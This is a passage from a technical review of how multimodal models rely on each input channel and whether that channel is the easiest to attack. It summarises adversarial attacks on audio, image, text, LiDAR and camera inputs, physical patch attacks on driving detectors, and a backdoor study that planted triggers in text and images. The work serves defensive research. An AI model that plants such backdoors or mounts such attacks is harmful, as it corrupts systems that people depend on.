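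The first bracket is the gain from adding sound when the model has neither channel, and the second is the gain when it already has the picture. Suppose accuracy is 20% with neither channel, 50% with the picture, 80% with the sound and 90% with both. The Shapley value of the sound is then $\tfrac12(60) + \tfrac12(40) = 50$ points, and that of the picture is $\tfrac12(30) + \tfrac12(10) = 20$. Shapley values always add up to the total gain, which here is the 70 points from 20% to 90%. A removal test on the same model gives 40 points for sound and 10 for the picture. Sound dominates on both measures, by a ratio of 2.5 with Shapley values and 4 with the removal test.

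The averaging hides whether a classifier can work from either channel or needs both, which matters more to an attacker. The table adds two other imaginary classifiers, one of each kind.

| Classifier | Neither | Picture only | Sound only | Both | Loss if picture / sound removed | Shapley value of picture / sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours sound | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 10 / 40 | 20 / 50 |
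| Works from either | 20 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 / 0 | 35 / 35 |
| Needs both | 20 | 20 | 20 | 90 | 70 / 70 | 35 / 35 |

The second and third classifiers have identical Shapley values, so a defender who saw only those values could not tell them apart. But corrupting a single channel ruins the third classifier and has no effect on the second.

Shapley values also depend on what $v$ measures. In the Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark, text had the largest value in all ten models, but audio had a negative value in seven. Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that audio is actively detrimental in most models, but their accuracy figures for the separate conditions suggest that the negative values come mostly from the scoring. The correct response is nearly always the factual answer when at least one channel is intact, and nearly always to abstain when all three are corrupted. The value of audio alone therefore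 comes from comparing accuracy on two different tasks, answering and abstaining.

Gemini 2.0, for example, had an accuracy of 81.8% with everything corrupted, because it usually abstained, and 10.2% with only the audio intact. With three channels, this comparison has a weight of one third, so it contributes −23.9 points to audio's Shapley value of −24.2. Averaged over the ten models, intact audio added 1.8 points when the video was also intact, 4.3 when the text was, and 0.7 when both were. The three models with positive audio values were also the three that scored lowest with everything corrupted, so the sign of the audio value depends largely on how well a model abstains. Audio's low value compared with text does not have this problem, since the removal test shows it too.

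*MM-SHAP* (2022), an earlier method, uses the model's output as $v$ instead of accuracy. It computes Shapley values for individual tokens, the units into which a model divides its input, and reports what share of the total comes from text and what share from images. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that these shares ignore direction. An image token counts the same whether it pushes the model toward or away from the answer it would have given without the image. Their own score separates the two effects by keeping the sign. Across nine vision-language models on a benchmark of language bias, accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth of cases with the least pull toward the answer given without the image to 15% in the tenth with the most.

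Calculating exact token-level values for $N$ tokens takes a number of model evaluations that grows as $2^N$, and one image can have over a thousand tokens. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues therefore train a second network to estimate the values. To get a value for each channel, they average its token values instead of adding them up, because the numbers of text and image tokens can differ greatly.

### Attention shares

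Attention weights are cheap to read, since the model computes them anyway. The Modality Dominance Index puts a number on the per-token definition of text dominance that Wu and colleagues use. If text tokens receive a total attention of $A_T$ and the other tokens $A_O$, and there are $|\mathcal{T}|$ and $|\mathcal{O}|$ of them, the index is

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T / |\mathcal{T}|}{A_O / |\mathcal{O}|}$$

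Wu and colleagues found index values above 1, which indicate text dominance, for images, video, audio and time series. The values were usually higher in later layers than in the first ones. In the last two layers of the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the index was 33 on a set of image questions.

In those same layers, text received more attention per token, but the image tokens together received 54% of the total because there were about 3,600 of them and only about 120 text tokens. The opposite happened in GraphGPT-7B, a model that reads graphs (networks of nodes and links). Its index was 0.20, so a graph token received five times the attention of a text token, but text received 86% of the total. In both models, the dominant channel depends on whether attention is divided by the number of tokens.

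The index also rises when the input gains no new information. Wu and colleagues kept the text fixed and repeated the non-text tokens five or ten times. Tenfold repetition raised the late-layer index from 1.2 to 8.7 for an audio model, from 3.5 to 16.3 for a time-series model, and from 0.20 to 1.35 for GraphGPT-7B, which changed from graph-dominant to text-dominant. The researchers also removed 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping those that the image encoder had attended to most. This cut the index from 15.6 to 3.5, while accuracy stayed at about 33%.

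Attention can even contradict the results of removing a channel. Wu and colleagues sorted questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B into five groups by their index and then removed the images. Accuracy fell from 30% to 10% in the most text-dominant group and rose from 15% to 20% in the least text-dominant group. The model therefore depended on the image most where attention suggested it did so least. This is one model on one set of questions, but other studies also found attention unreliable. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that many image tokens with high attention weights were unimportant to information flow. Cascone and colleagues found that attention scores agreed less well with the effects of removing a channel than most other attribution methods they tried did.

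### Interventions on internal activations

The last family of measures changes the model's internal state and checks whether its answer changes. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, gave vision-language models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. They asked what colour the strawberry was in the picture and, separately, what colour strawberries usually are, and kept only the cases where a model answered both correctly. They used activation patching to test whether a component is enough to produce a behaviour. This meant storing the component's output during one question, inserting it while the model was answering the other, and checking whether the answer changed. They also used ablation, which sets a component's output to zero, to test whether the behaviour needs that component.

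Ablating the most influential 2.5–4.8% of attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention, switched 68–96% of the answers about usual colours to the colour in the picture, but changed at most 7.5% of the answers that already followed the picture. In two of the three model families, these heads moved attention between image and text when the question changed. In the third, PaliGemma, they attended to much the same places but read different content there, so a measure of attention share would have missed the change.

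Lietzow and colleagues studied conflict between an image and the model's stored knowledge, so their results do not rank input channels. Hua and colleagues come closer to such a ranking, by amplifying or reversing the output of single attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL while an image and a caption disagreed. Some heads promoted whichever channel the question asked about, and others always promoted the image or always the caption. The balance between two channels can therefore depend on a few small components. However, Hua and colleagues edited activations directly, while an attacker would need an input that has the same effect, and such an input may not exist.

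### Position, token count and task

How strongly a channel dominates a model's answers can depend on the order of the evidence, so dominance is not a fixed property of the model. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models an image or a speech recording along with a text that contradicted it, and told them to answer from the image or recording. They then swapped the order of the two sources and changed nothing else. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, putting the image or recording last raised the share of answers that followed it by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. When the text was unrelated rather than contradictory, the swap changed that share by at most 5.8 points.

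Order changed the size of the preference more often than its direction. Switching the order moved the share of answers following the image or recording across 50% in only three of the twelve combinations. In six others, most answers followed the text in both orders, and in the remaining three, most followed the image.

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found more reversals. They gave 13 models two contradictory passages, one as ordinary text and one as a picture of text. Swapping the order of the passages reversed the preferred form in eight models on one dataset and in six on the other. On the first dataset, OmniVinci went from strongly preferring the text to strongly preferring the picture, but on the second it had almost no preference in either order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, however, leaned toward the picture in every condition, and two LLaVA models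 always leaned toward the text.

The position of the instructions also matters. An earlier study concluded that models follow the text more when the image comes last, but it had moved the task instructions along with the text. Li and colleagues repeated that design on 807 questions and also found that placing the image last reduced answers that followed the image, by 28.6 points. When they kept the instructions before both sources, placing the image last increased those answers by 9.5 points.

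Token count also affects measures other than attention. In all nine models that Cascone and colleagues studied, video contributed more than audio in total, but audio contributed more per token in eight of them. Both figures are correct, but the total is closer to what a defender wants to know, because an attacker who controls the video controls all of its tokens.

The task format can also reverse a ranking. On multiple-choice questions in the Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark, models with two channels corrupted did best when the text was intact, averaging 79.6%. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the answer options for two of the models, keeping only the text intact gave the lowest accuracy of the three channels, between 0.8% and 4.3%. Corrupting only the text still lowered accuracy more than corrupting either of the other channels alone.

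These effects are so large that one index measured in one layout is weak evidence of which channel a model relies on. A ranking of channels is more trustworthy if it holds for both orders of the evidence, across several tasks, and under a measure that does not divide by token count. The very low reliance on audio in the Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark holds for both answer formats, and the preferences of the LLaVA models in the study by Lee and colleagues hold for both orders. Many of the other preferences depend on both the model and the prompt layout, so an attacker who can choose where the false material appears may be able to change which channel the model follows.

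### Average influence and worst-case sensitivity

Removal, conflict counts and Shapley values all estimate average influence over the examples and substitutes the researcher chose. Attention shares do not measure influence. Cascone and colleagues swapped soundtracks between clips, looked at the captions, and found a case that averages hide. Video dominated Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's captions overall, but when the model mentioned the event it could only hear, audio contributed 5.90 to the score of the words for that event and video contributed nothing.

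Replacement and conflict tests set a lower limit on what an attacker could do, because every changed answer proves that at least one allowed input can change it. Averaging the results across substitutes weakens that limit. Suppose a researcher tries ten misleading soundtracks and each changes the answers to a different 5% of the questions. The average effect is 5%, but an attacker who picks the best soundtrack for each question succeeds on 50%. The same data give a much better estimate of the danger if the researcher counts the questions on which at least one substitute works.

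Among these methods, a gradient-based search by Cai and colleagues comes closest to worst-case sensitivity. In addition to applying fixed perturbations, they use the model's gradients to look for the change to the irrelevant channel that damages the answer most, within a set limit. They use this search to train more robust models, but it could also serve as a measurement. It could miss the most damaging change, which would make a channel look safer than it is. Because it alters encoded tokens, much as VARMAT's attacker alters encoded features, it could also find changes that match no real input, which would make the channel look more dangerous than it is. Searching over real inputs would remove this second error, but that would be attacking the channel rather than measuring reliance on it.

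## Experiments that attack each channel of the same model

The most direct test of the concentration claim is to attack each channel of one trained model separately. The model's design, training data and scoring stay the same, so any difference in damage comes from the channels or from the attacks on them. Reliance has to be measured independently of the attack results, because a researcher who infers that a model relies on audio from how easy audio is to attack has not tested the claim.

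### Sound and vision on Kinetics-Sounds

Yang and colleagues ran this kind of test on classifiers that identify 31 kinds of action in Kinetics-Sounds clips. Their stronger attack was projected gradient descent, a white-box method that alters an input in small steps, each chosen to raise the model's error, while keeping the altered input within a set distance of the original. They used the same limit on Euclidean distance for both channels. In separate trials, they removed each channel. The table gives the percentage of clips that each model classified correctly.

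| Training method | Both intact | Vision removed | Audio removed | Vision attacked | Audio attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 48.0 | 23.0 | 61.6 | 11.0 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 48.3 | 43.0 | 65.6 | 15.7 |
| MinSim+ExFMem | 62.7 | 46.6 | 23.9 | 57.6 | 31.4 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 48.2 | 26.2 | 63.2 | 36.9 |
| Mixup | 66.9 | 45.0 | 25.6 | 62.6 | 14.7 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 32.7 |

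Gradient Blending is designed to keep a model from neglecting one channel. The next three methods and CRMT, Yang and colleagues' own method, are designed to improve robustness.

With ordinary training, removing audio lowered performance by 41 points and removing vision lowered it by 16, so the model relied more on audio. Attacking audio also did far more damage than attacking vision. The removal test involves no attack, so this result supports the concentration claim. The three existing robustness methods gave the same ranking on both measurements. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues offer estimates of η (a channel's weight times its slope) and of the distance each channel can withstand as further evidence of preference, but both describe vulnerability, so neither measures preference independently.

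The ordinary model did worse with attacked audio than with no audio, but better with attacked pictures than with no pictures. An attacker limited to this distance could not cancel out the information in the pictures, though a larger distance might have produced a very different result.

The other rows make it doubtful that reliance explains the whole gap. Under ordinary training, removing audio and removing vision gave accuracies 25 points apart. Gradient Blending cut this difference to about 5 points, but attacks on audio still left accuracy 50 points lower than attacks on vision, almost the same gap as before. CRMT made the model rely slightly more on vision, yet audio was still much easier to attack. When Yang and colleagues combined CRMT with adversarial training, the model relied more clearly on vision, with 54.7% accuracy without vision and 62.6% without audio. Even so, accuracy was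 46.4% under attacks on audio and 69.8% under attacks on vision. A defender who used the removal test to choose one channel to protect in that model would have chosen vision, even though audio was more vulnerable. The audio encoder may have been more sensitive to small changes in its input, or the shared distance limit may have been looser for sound than for pictures.

Yang and colleagues also attacked a transformer trained on VGGSound, a larger set of video clips with sound. Its accuracy was 43.1% under attacks on vision and 22.8% under attacks on audio, but they report no removal test for that model.

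### Attacks on encoded features

Zhang and colleagues, who developed VARMAT, attacked one channel at a time in HighMMT, a transformer that accepts many types of input. They used CMU-MOSEI and UR-FUNNY, a humour-recognition dataset, both of which supply video, text and audio. The accuracy HighMMT kept under attack differed markedly between channels, and on CMU-MOSEI video was the most vulnerable. Models for other sentiment datasets often depend most on text. If HighMMT does too, its vulnerability to video attacks would count against the concentration claim, but Zhang and colleagues did not separately measure how much it relies on each channel.

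VARMAT attacks encoded features, so it can apply the same kind of limit to words, sounds and pictures, and it works on datasets that supply only pre-extracted features. But this leaves the encoders out of the comparison. For example, the largest permitted change to the pixels might move the video features by 1 unit, while the largest permitted change to the sound moves the audio features by 10. An experiment that allows a movement of 5 units on both channels might then find video weaker, although a real attacker could do more through audio. The ranking therefore applies to the part of the model after the encoders and may not hold for an attacker who has to act through a camera or microphone.

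### Pictures and words in hateful memes

A hateful-meme detector classifies whether a picture and the words printed on it are hateful in combination. Some memes in the standard dataset, Hateful Memes, have a harmless counterpart with the same words and a different picture, so a model must use both channels to do the task properly.

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (2020), Evtimov, Howes and colleagues attacked six such models and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong. Image attacks with full access to the models that had trained their own image encoders changed 98% of the answers, while text attacks with full access changed at most 30%. Attackers who had only the training data, and so had to build a substitute model, changed 44% through images and 16–19% through text. Evtimov and colleagues describe the models as "heavily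 text-dependent", so the results look like a clear counterexample to the concentration claim.

This reading has two problems. First, the attacks differed in strength as well as in channel, because the image attacks could adjust every pixel using gradients, while the text attacks searched through small character changes under a tight limit that kept the words readable. Second, Evtimov and colleagues did not establish text dependence with a balanced removal test. The closest they came was scrambling the words beyond recognition, which changed no more than 30% of the correct answers, and they ran no equivalent trial for pictures. Other evidence on which channel matters more in this task is mixed. *Text or Image?* (2024) argues that text carries much more of the useful information, but cites a gradient-based analysis that found images twice as important as text in models' predictions.

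The experiments show that an attacker's access can matter more than which modality the model relies on most. Some of the models took their image features from a public object detector that their developers had not retrained. An attacker with access only to that detector could change 45% of the correct answers by altering the image.

*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) used the same dataset to test CLIP, a model that encodes images and text into a shared space. It reported F1, which combines the share of hateful memes that a model finds with the share of the memes it flags that are hateful. A one-step gradient attack reduced F1 from 75.00 to 64.00 through vision and to 63.55 through language. A multi-step attack reduced it to 62.34 and 62.29, respectively. The language attacks therefore reduced F1 by 0.45 and 0.05 points more than the image attacks,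 differences so small that they are best treated as a tie. The abstract nevertheless says that vision is consistently the weaker side and that image attacks reduce F1 more. Image attacks did shift the encoded inputs more, but a larger shift does not necessarily cause more wrong answers. Without a measurement of how much CLIP relies on each channel, the tie is not evidence for or against the concentration claim.

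### Earlier single-source studies

Researchers first used this design to ask whether a second channel protects a model when the first one fails. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene using a colour image and a thermal one. Both inputs are images on the same 0–255 scale, so their attack limits are easier to compare than those for pictures and words. In a one-step attack with the smallest limit, the network kept 41.9% of its original score after an attack on colour and 54.6% after one on thermal. With the largest limit, it kept 35.0% and 34.2%, making thermal slightly more vulnerable. Under a multi-step attack, colour was slightly more vulnerable at every limit. Yu and colleagues did not measure which channel the network relied on, but their results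 show that a ranking of channels can depend on the attack's method and strength.

*Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* extended the design to three channels and three tasks. It also reports how well a model trained without a given channel did, which gives some idea of how much the task needs that channel. The table shows a standard fusion model's accuracy on sentiment (positive or negative) and kitchen actions, and its average precision on detecting cars, all as percentages.

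| Task | Channel | All channels, no attack | Trained without the channel | Channel attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Audio | 79.8 | 78.6 | 56.9 |
| | Video | 79.8 | 73.4 | 51.2 |
| | Text | 79.8 | 69.8 | 39.5 |
| Car detection | Camera | 93.5 | 90.4 | 14.3 |
| | LiDAR depth | 93.5 | 93.2 | 1.6 |
| | Stereo depth | 93.5 | 92.8 | 3.6 |
| Kitchen actions | Vision | 30.2 | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| | Motion | 30.2 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
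| | Audio | 30.2 | 25.6 | 0.0 |

For sentiment, ranking the channels by how hard they are to do without gives the same order as ranking them by how much damage an attack does. Text came first in both, even though the attacker could replace only one word per sentence. For car detection, one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, was the easiest channel to do without, but an attack on its depth map did the most harm. The kitchen results can't be used to rank the channels by attack damage, because the attacks were strong enough to reduce accuracy to zero through any of them.

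The reversal for cars is weaker evidence than it appears. Training a model without LiDAR shows that the other sensors can replace its information, but not how much the original model, trained on all three channels, used it. That model may still have relied heavily on LiDAR. In Kim and Ghosh's linear example, equally accurate models can divide their reliance on shared information in different ways. To measure the original model's reliance on LiDAR, a researcher would have to remove LiDAR from the model that was attacked.

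### Cameras, LiDAR and radar

Many experimental driving systems combine camera images with LiDAR to locate cars and pedestrians in three dimensions. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked six of these camera-LiDAR detectors through the camera alone. They considered the camera the less important sensor because LiDAR-only detectors perform much better than camera-only ones. They also chose it because printed patches are cheap, while attacks on LiDAR may need lasers or industrial 3D printers.

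Attaching an adversarial patch to the target object lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, with large drops in all six models. Cheng and colleagues also photographed real pedestrians with a printed patch and combined the photographs with unaltered LiDAR data. The pedestrians' average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. Patches on the road or other background were less dependable. They reduced one detector's mean average precision, an overall accuracy score, from 0.824 to 0.353 and another's from 0.886 to 0.553, but had almost no effect on the other four. Attacking those four therefore required access to the object itself.

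These attacks succeeded through the sensor that performs worse on its own, which is probably also the one the detectors rely on less. But a sensor's performance on its own doesn't establish how much the detectors rely on it, and Cheng and colleagues did not attack LiDAR for comparison. LiDAR attacks might have been even more effective, so the results don't refute the concentration claim. They are stronger evidence against the redundancy claim, because the LiDAR data was intact throughout and a defence that only keeps LiDAR data clean would not have stopped these attacks.

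In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera and the radar one at a time in five models that detect objects or estimate depth. Camera attacks caused severe losses at moderate strength, while radar attacks had smaller effects that varied with the task. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' dependence on detailed camera features and to the way the models filter and weight sparse radar readings. This agrees with the concentration claim, but the dependence is their interpretation, not a separate measurement. The eight camera attacks also differ in kind from the three radar attacks. Most of the camera attacks blur the image without searching for the change that would most mislead the model. Measuring how much performance falls when an image is blurred is close to a removal test, so we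 would expect the damage from these attacks to match the model's reliance on the camera. Worst-case attacks might rank the sensors differently.

Which sensor is more sensitive may also depend on the task. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the DejaVu attack delays data from one sensor. Delaying LiDAR by a single frame reduced 3D detection accuracy by 88.5%, and delaying the camera by three frames reduced object tracking accuracy by 73%. Because these results differ in both task and length of delay, they don't show which sensor is more sensitive, but they suggest that a ranking for detection may not hold for tracking.

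Attackers in the physical world may also be unable to alter just one channel, or have no reason to. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes 3D-printed objects that fool camera and LiDAR together, and a single object that also affects radar. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) notes that fusion makes such attacks harder than attacks on one sensor, but that changes to a single channel can still affect the fused result.

### Backdoors planted in two channels

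In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that teach the model to produce a chosen output whenever a certain trigger appears. The model otherwise behaves normally. In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) planted one trigger in the picture and another in the text given to an image-editing model. They found that the backdoor worked almost entirely through text, an effect they call backdoor modality collapse.

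To measure this, they scored each output by how much closer it was to the attacker's target than to the correct image, and computed the Shapley value of each trigger. Over 18 combinations of triggers and poisoning methods, the text trigger's value ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 and the image trigger's from 0.004 to 0.14. They also computed an interaction term, where $v$ is the score when only the triggers in brackets are present:

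$$\mathcal{I} = v(\{I,T\}) - v(\{I\}) - v(\{T\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

All 18 interaction values were negative, meaning that the triggers achieved less together than the sum of their separate effects. In one case, the image trigger had a Shapley value of 0.106 and the interaction was −0.219. With two channels, a trigger's effect alone is its Shapley value minus half the interaction, and its effect when the other trigger is already present is its Shapley value plus half the interaction. The image trigger therefore had an effect of 0.216 alone but added nothing (−0.003) once the text trigger was present.

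The image channel can still be attacked despite the collapse. When Wang and colleagues planted a trigger in only one channel, the image triggers succeeded in 61–78% of attempts and the text triggers in 99.6%. They suggest that text triggers provide a stronger and more consistent training signal, so the model learns them and neglects the image triggers, but they did not test this explanation directly.

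The model's ordinary task makes the result harder to reconcile with the concentration claim. On clean examples, the model had to reproduce the input photograph, and the text was only a caption. Nearly all the information it needed was in the picture, yet the backdoor worked through the text. Wang and colleagues did not run a removal test on clean examples, but one would probably have identified the image channel as dominant. The finding comes from one editing model and one collection of face photographs, and it applies to an attacker who can influence training. It may still be a real counterpart to the hypothetical robot policy that ignored every instruction except a few strange strings.

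### Which studies measured reliance separately

Only Yang and colleagues attacked every channel and also used a separate method to test how much the same trained models relied on each one. The partial measurements in the table compare models trained with different sets of channels, so they show what each channel can contribute but not how much the attacked model used it.

| Study | Channels attacked separately | Separate measurement of reliance | Most attackable channel |
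|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Vision, audio | Yes, by removal | Audio, even in models that relied more on vision |
| Zhang and colleagues (VARMAT) | Video, text, audio | No | Video on CMU-MOSEI |
| Evtimov and colleagues | Image, text | No, text dependence asserted | Image, with unequal attacks |
| *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* | Image, text | No | Practically a tie |
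| Yu and colleagues | Colour, thermal | No | Usually colour |
| *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* | Three per task | Partial, by training without a channel | Text for sentiment, LiDAR depth for cars, no ranking for kitchen actions |
| Cheng and colleagues | Camera only | Partial, from single-sensor performance | No ranking possible |
| Zhou and colleagues | Camera, radar | No, inferred from model design | Camera |
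| Wang and colleagues (backdoors) | Image, text | No, triggers only | Text |

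## How far robot policies depend on the camera rather than the instruction

Most studies that attacked several channels did not measure which one the model relied on. Researchers have measured many times how much robot policies rely on the camera and the typed instruction, mostly on a simulated benchmark called LIBERO. Many results suggest that the camera dominates, but some of the most recent suggest that the instruction does.

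### The four LIBERO suites

LIBERO puts a simulated robot arm in front of household objects and gives it short tasks. Developers usually fine-tune a policy on LIBERO's demonstrations and then report how often it completes the same tasks. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes four suites of ten tasks, with 50 fixed starting arrangements for each task. The Spatial tasks identify a bowl by its position, such as next to the cookie box. The Object tasks name a grocery item to pick up, and the Long tasks join two steps. The Goal tasks all take place in one scene, where the robot may have to put a bowl in a drawer or on the stove.

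Outside Goal, each task has its own layout, so a policy can learn to recognise the task from the picture. The layouts also hardly vary. In six of the ten Object tasks, the target is in the same spot in all 50 arrangements, and in the other four it moves by at most 1.9 cm. Only Goal uses the same scene for ten different tasks, so it is the only one where a policy needs the instruction to know what to do.

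### Reworded instructions, blank text and black frames

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies while changing one condition at a time. Rewording the instruction lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average. Moving the external camera lowered it by about 62 points, and changing the arm's starting pose lowered it by about 60. Other visual changes did much less harm than moving the camera. New textures for the table and background lowered success by about 23 points, slightly less than rewording did.

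This comparison of the two channels is unfair because moving the camera changes almost every pixel, while rewording keeps the meaning of the instruction. Rewording would not hurt a policy that understood language perfectly, but it also would not hurt one that ignored the instruction. The released benchmark is also flawed. Ide and colleagues found that 84.7% of its instructions end in stray text describing the test settings. Removing that text changed the success of OpenVLA-OFT and π0, two of the ten policies, by at most 8.2 points, so it explains little of their drop in success under camera changes.

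Fei and colleagues ran three harsher tests to find out whether the policies used language:

- **Blank instructions.** With no text at all, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on Object. Fei and colleagues report a significant loss only on Long. This is hard to accept for Goal, where a policy without an instruction cannot know which of ten tasks to perform, and two later studies found a collapse there.
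- **Replaced goals.** When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task.
- **Black frames.** With every camera blacked out, success was close to zero. With only the external camera blacked out, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials by using a second camera on the robot's wrist.

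The wrist camera also helped when the external camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT lost 37.4 points, while a version without the wrist camera lost 78.5. "The camera" can therefore refer to two separate inputs, and an attacker may not be able to reach both equally well.

### How much success survives without an instruction

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from three policies on all four suites. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on a policy built from the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, but trained one version without instructions from the start. The table gives success rates in percent.

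| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |
| | Removed in testing | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 96.9 |
| | Removed in testing | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| π0 | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
| | Removed in testing | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |
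| Qwen3-VL policy | Given | 97.8 | 98.8 | 97.4 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| | Never given | 90.2 | 99.6 | 9.8 | 86.0 | 71.4 |

All four policies' success rates fell sharply on Goal. Goal has ten tasks, and a policy that always performed the same one would score 10%, so three of the results are what we would expect from a policy that can handle the objects but can't identify the task.

Lian and colleagues' version without instructions shows that the pictures contain enough information to solve three of the suites. Fang and colleagues instead tested how well policies trained with both pictures and instructions perform when the instruction is blank, and the results differed greatly between policies. π0 failed most of the time, even though the pictures would have been enough on those three suites. Part of its drop in performance may come from the blank text itself, which is an unusual input for a policy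 that has always had an instruction.

Fang and colleagues also built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 tasks that gives LIBERO scenes new but feasible instructions. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% of trials and the scene's original task instead in 78.6%. The figures were 13.2% and 60.9% for π0.5, 9.6% and 45.0% for π0, and 13.8% and 39.3% for X-VLA. On one group of these tasks, removing the original target from the scene raised average success at the new task from 20% to 40% across OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and π0. This suggests that the familiar object had been drawing the arm away.

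The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle of three identical cups, plus one demonstration each for the left and right cups. When they asked for the left or right cup, the robot went for the middle one in 15 of 20 trials. When they used cans of three different drinks, with the same imbalance in training, the robot mistakenly took the can it had mostly been trained to pick up in only 1 of 20 trials.

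### Why training allows a policy to neglect the instruction

Lian and colleagues call this behaviour a vision shortcut and explain it with an inequality. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known. The conditional mutual information $I(a;\ell \mid v)$ measures how much the action and the instruction reveal about each other beyond what the image already reveals. Learning the action cannot remove more uncertainty about the instruction than the image has left, so

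$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

If ten Goal tasks are equally common in one scene, $H(\ell \mid v)$ is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits. It is zero if each scene always comes with the same instruction, and about 0.08 bits if a scene comes with one instruction 99% of the time and another 1%.

This limits how much a policy gains in training by using language. If training rewards a policy for giving high probability to the demonstrated action, the lowest average loss it can reach is $H(a \mid v)$ from the image alone and $H(a \mid v,\ell)$ from the image and instruction together. The difference is $I(a;\ell \mid v)$, so when the scene almost determines the instruction, a policy can ignore the instruction with almost no increase in loss. π0 and π0.5 use a loss based on squared error, so the amounts differ, but the gain is still zero if the scene determines the instruction completely.

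Lian and colleagues found a similarly small gain from instructions on RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark. Averaged over 24 tasks, a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for one trained with them. They also trained policies on two collections of real robot recordings, where the action loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The first loss is about 60% higher, so language probably did carry some information there, although they call the two losses comparable. Leaving out instructions reduced performance far more in unfamiliar scenes. On the SimplerEnv simulator, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while a policy of the same design with instructions averaged 55.2%.

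Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, point to another imbalance in the data. A demonstration with several hundred frames supplies several hundred image-action pairs but only one instruction, so the data vary far more in images and actions than in language.

However, the inequality describes the training data rather than the finished policy, so it shows that a policy can neglect the instruction without penalty, but not that it will. Lian and colleagues make the stronger claim that the collapse prevents a model from learning to depend on language at all beyond what the image supplies. π0's results are evidence against this, since its success rate fell from 94.2% to 18.5% when the instruction was missing.

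### When the instruction overrides the camera

A policy can also depend on the instruction more than the camera. In most LIBERO tasks, the target is in almost the same place in every demonstration, so the instruction nearly determines the movement. The policy can learn where each named object usually is and move there without using the camera to find it.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (November 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues distinguished between the two shortcuts by keeping an Object scene unchanged, asking for a different object in it, and recording where the gripper first closed. A policy that follows the scene should go to the original target's place. One that has memorised a place for each instruction should go where the requested object stood in its own training demonstrations, even though it is now elsewhere. A policy that combines the camera image and the instruction should go to where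 the requested object now stands.

| Policy | Episodes | Original target's place | Requested object's place in training | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The three π policies mostly responded to the instruction by moving to a remembered place, which Zhang and colleagues call an instruction shortcut. Three other policies mostly followed the scene. Almost none of the policies reached the object that was named in the instruction and visible to the camera.

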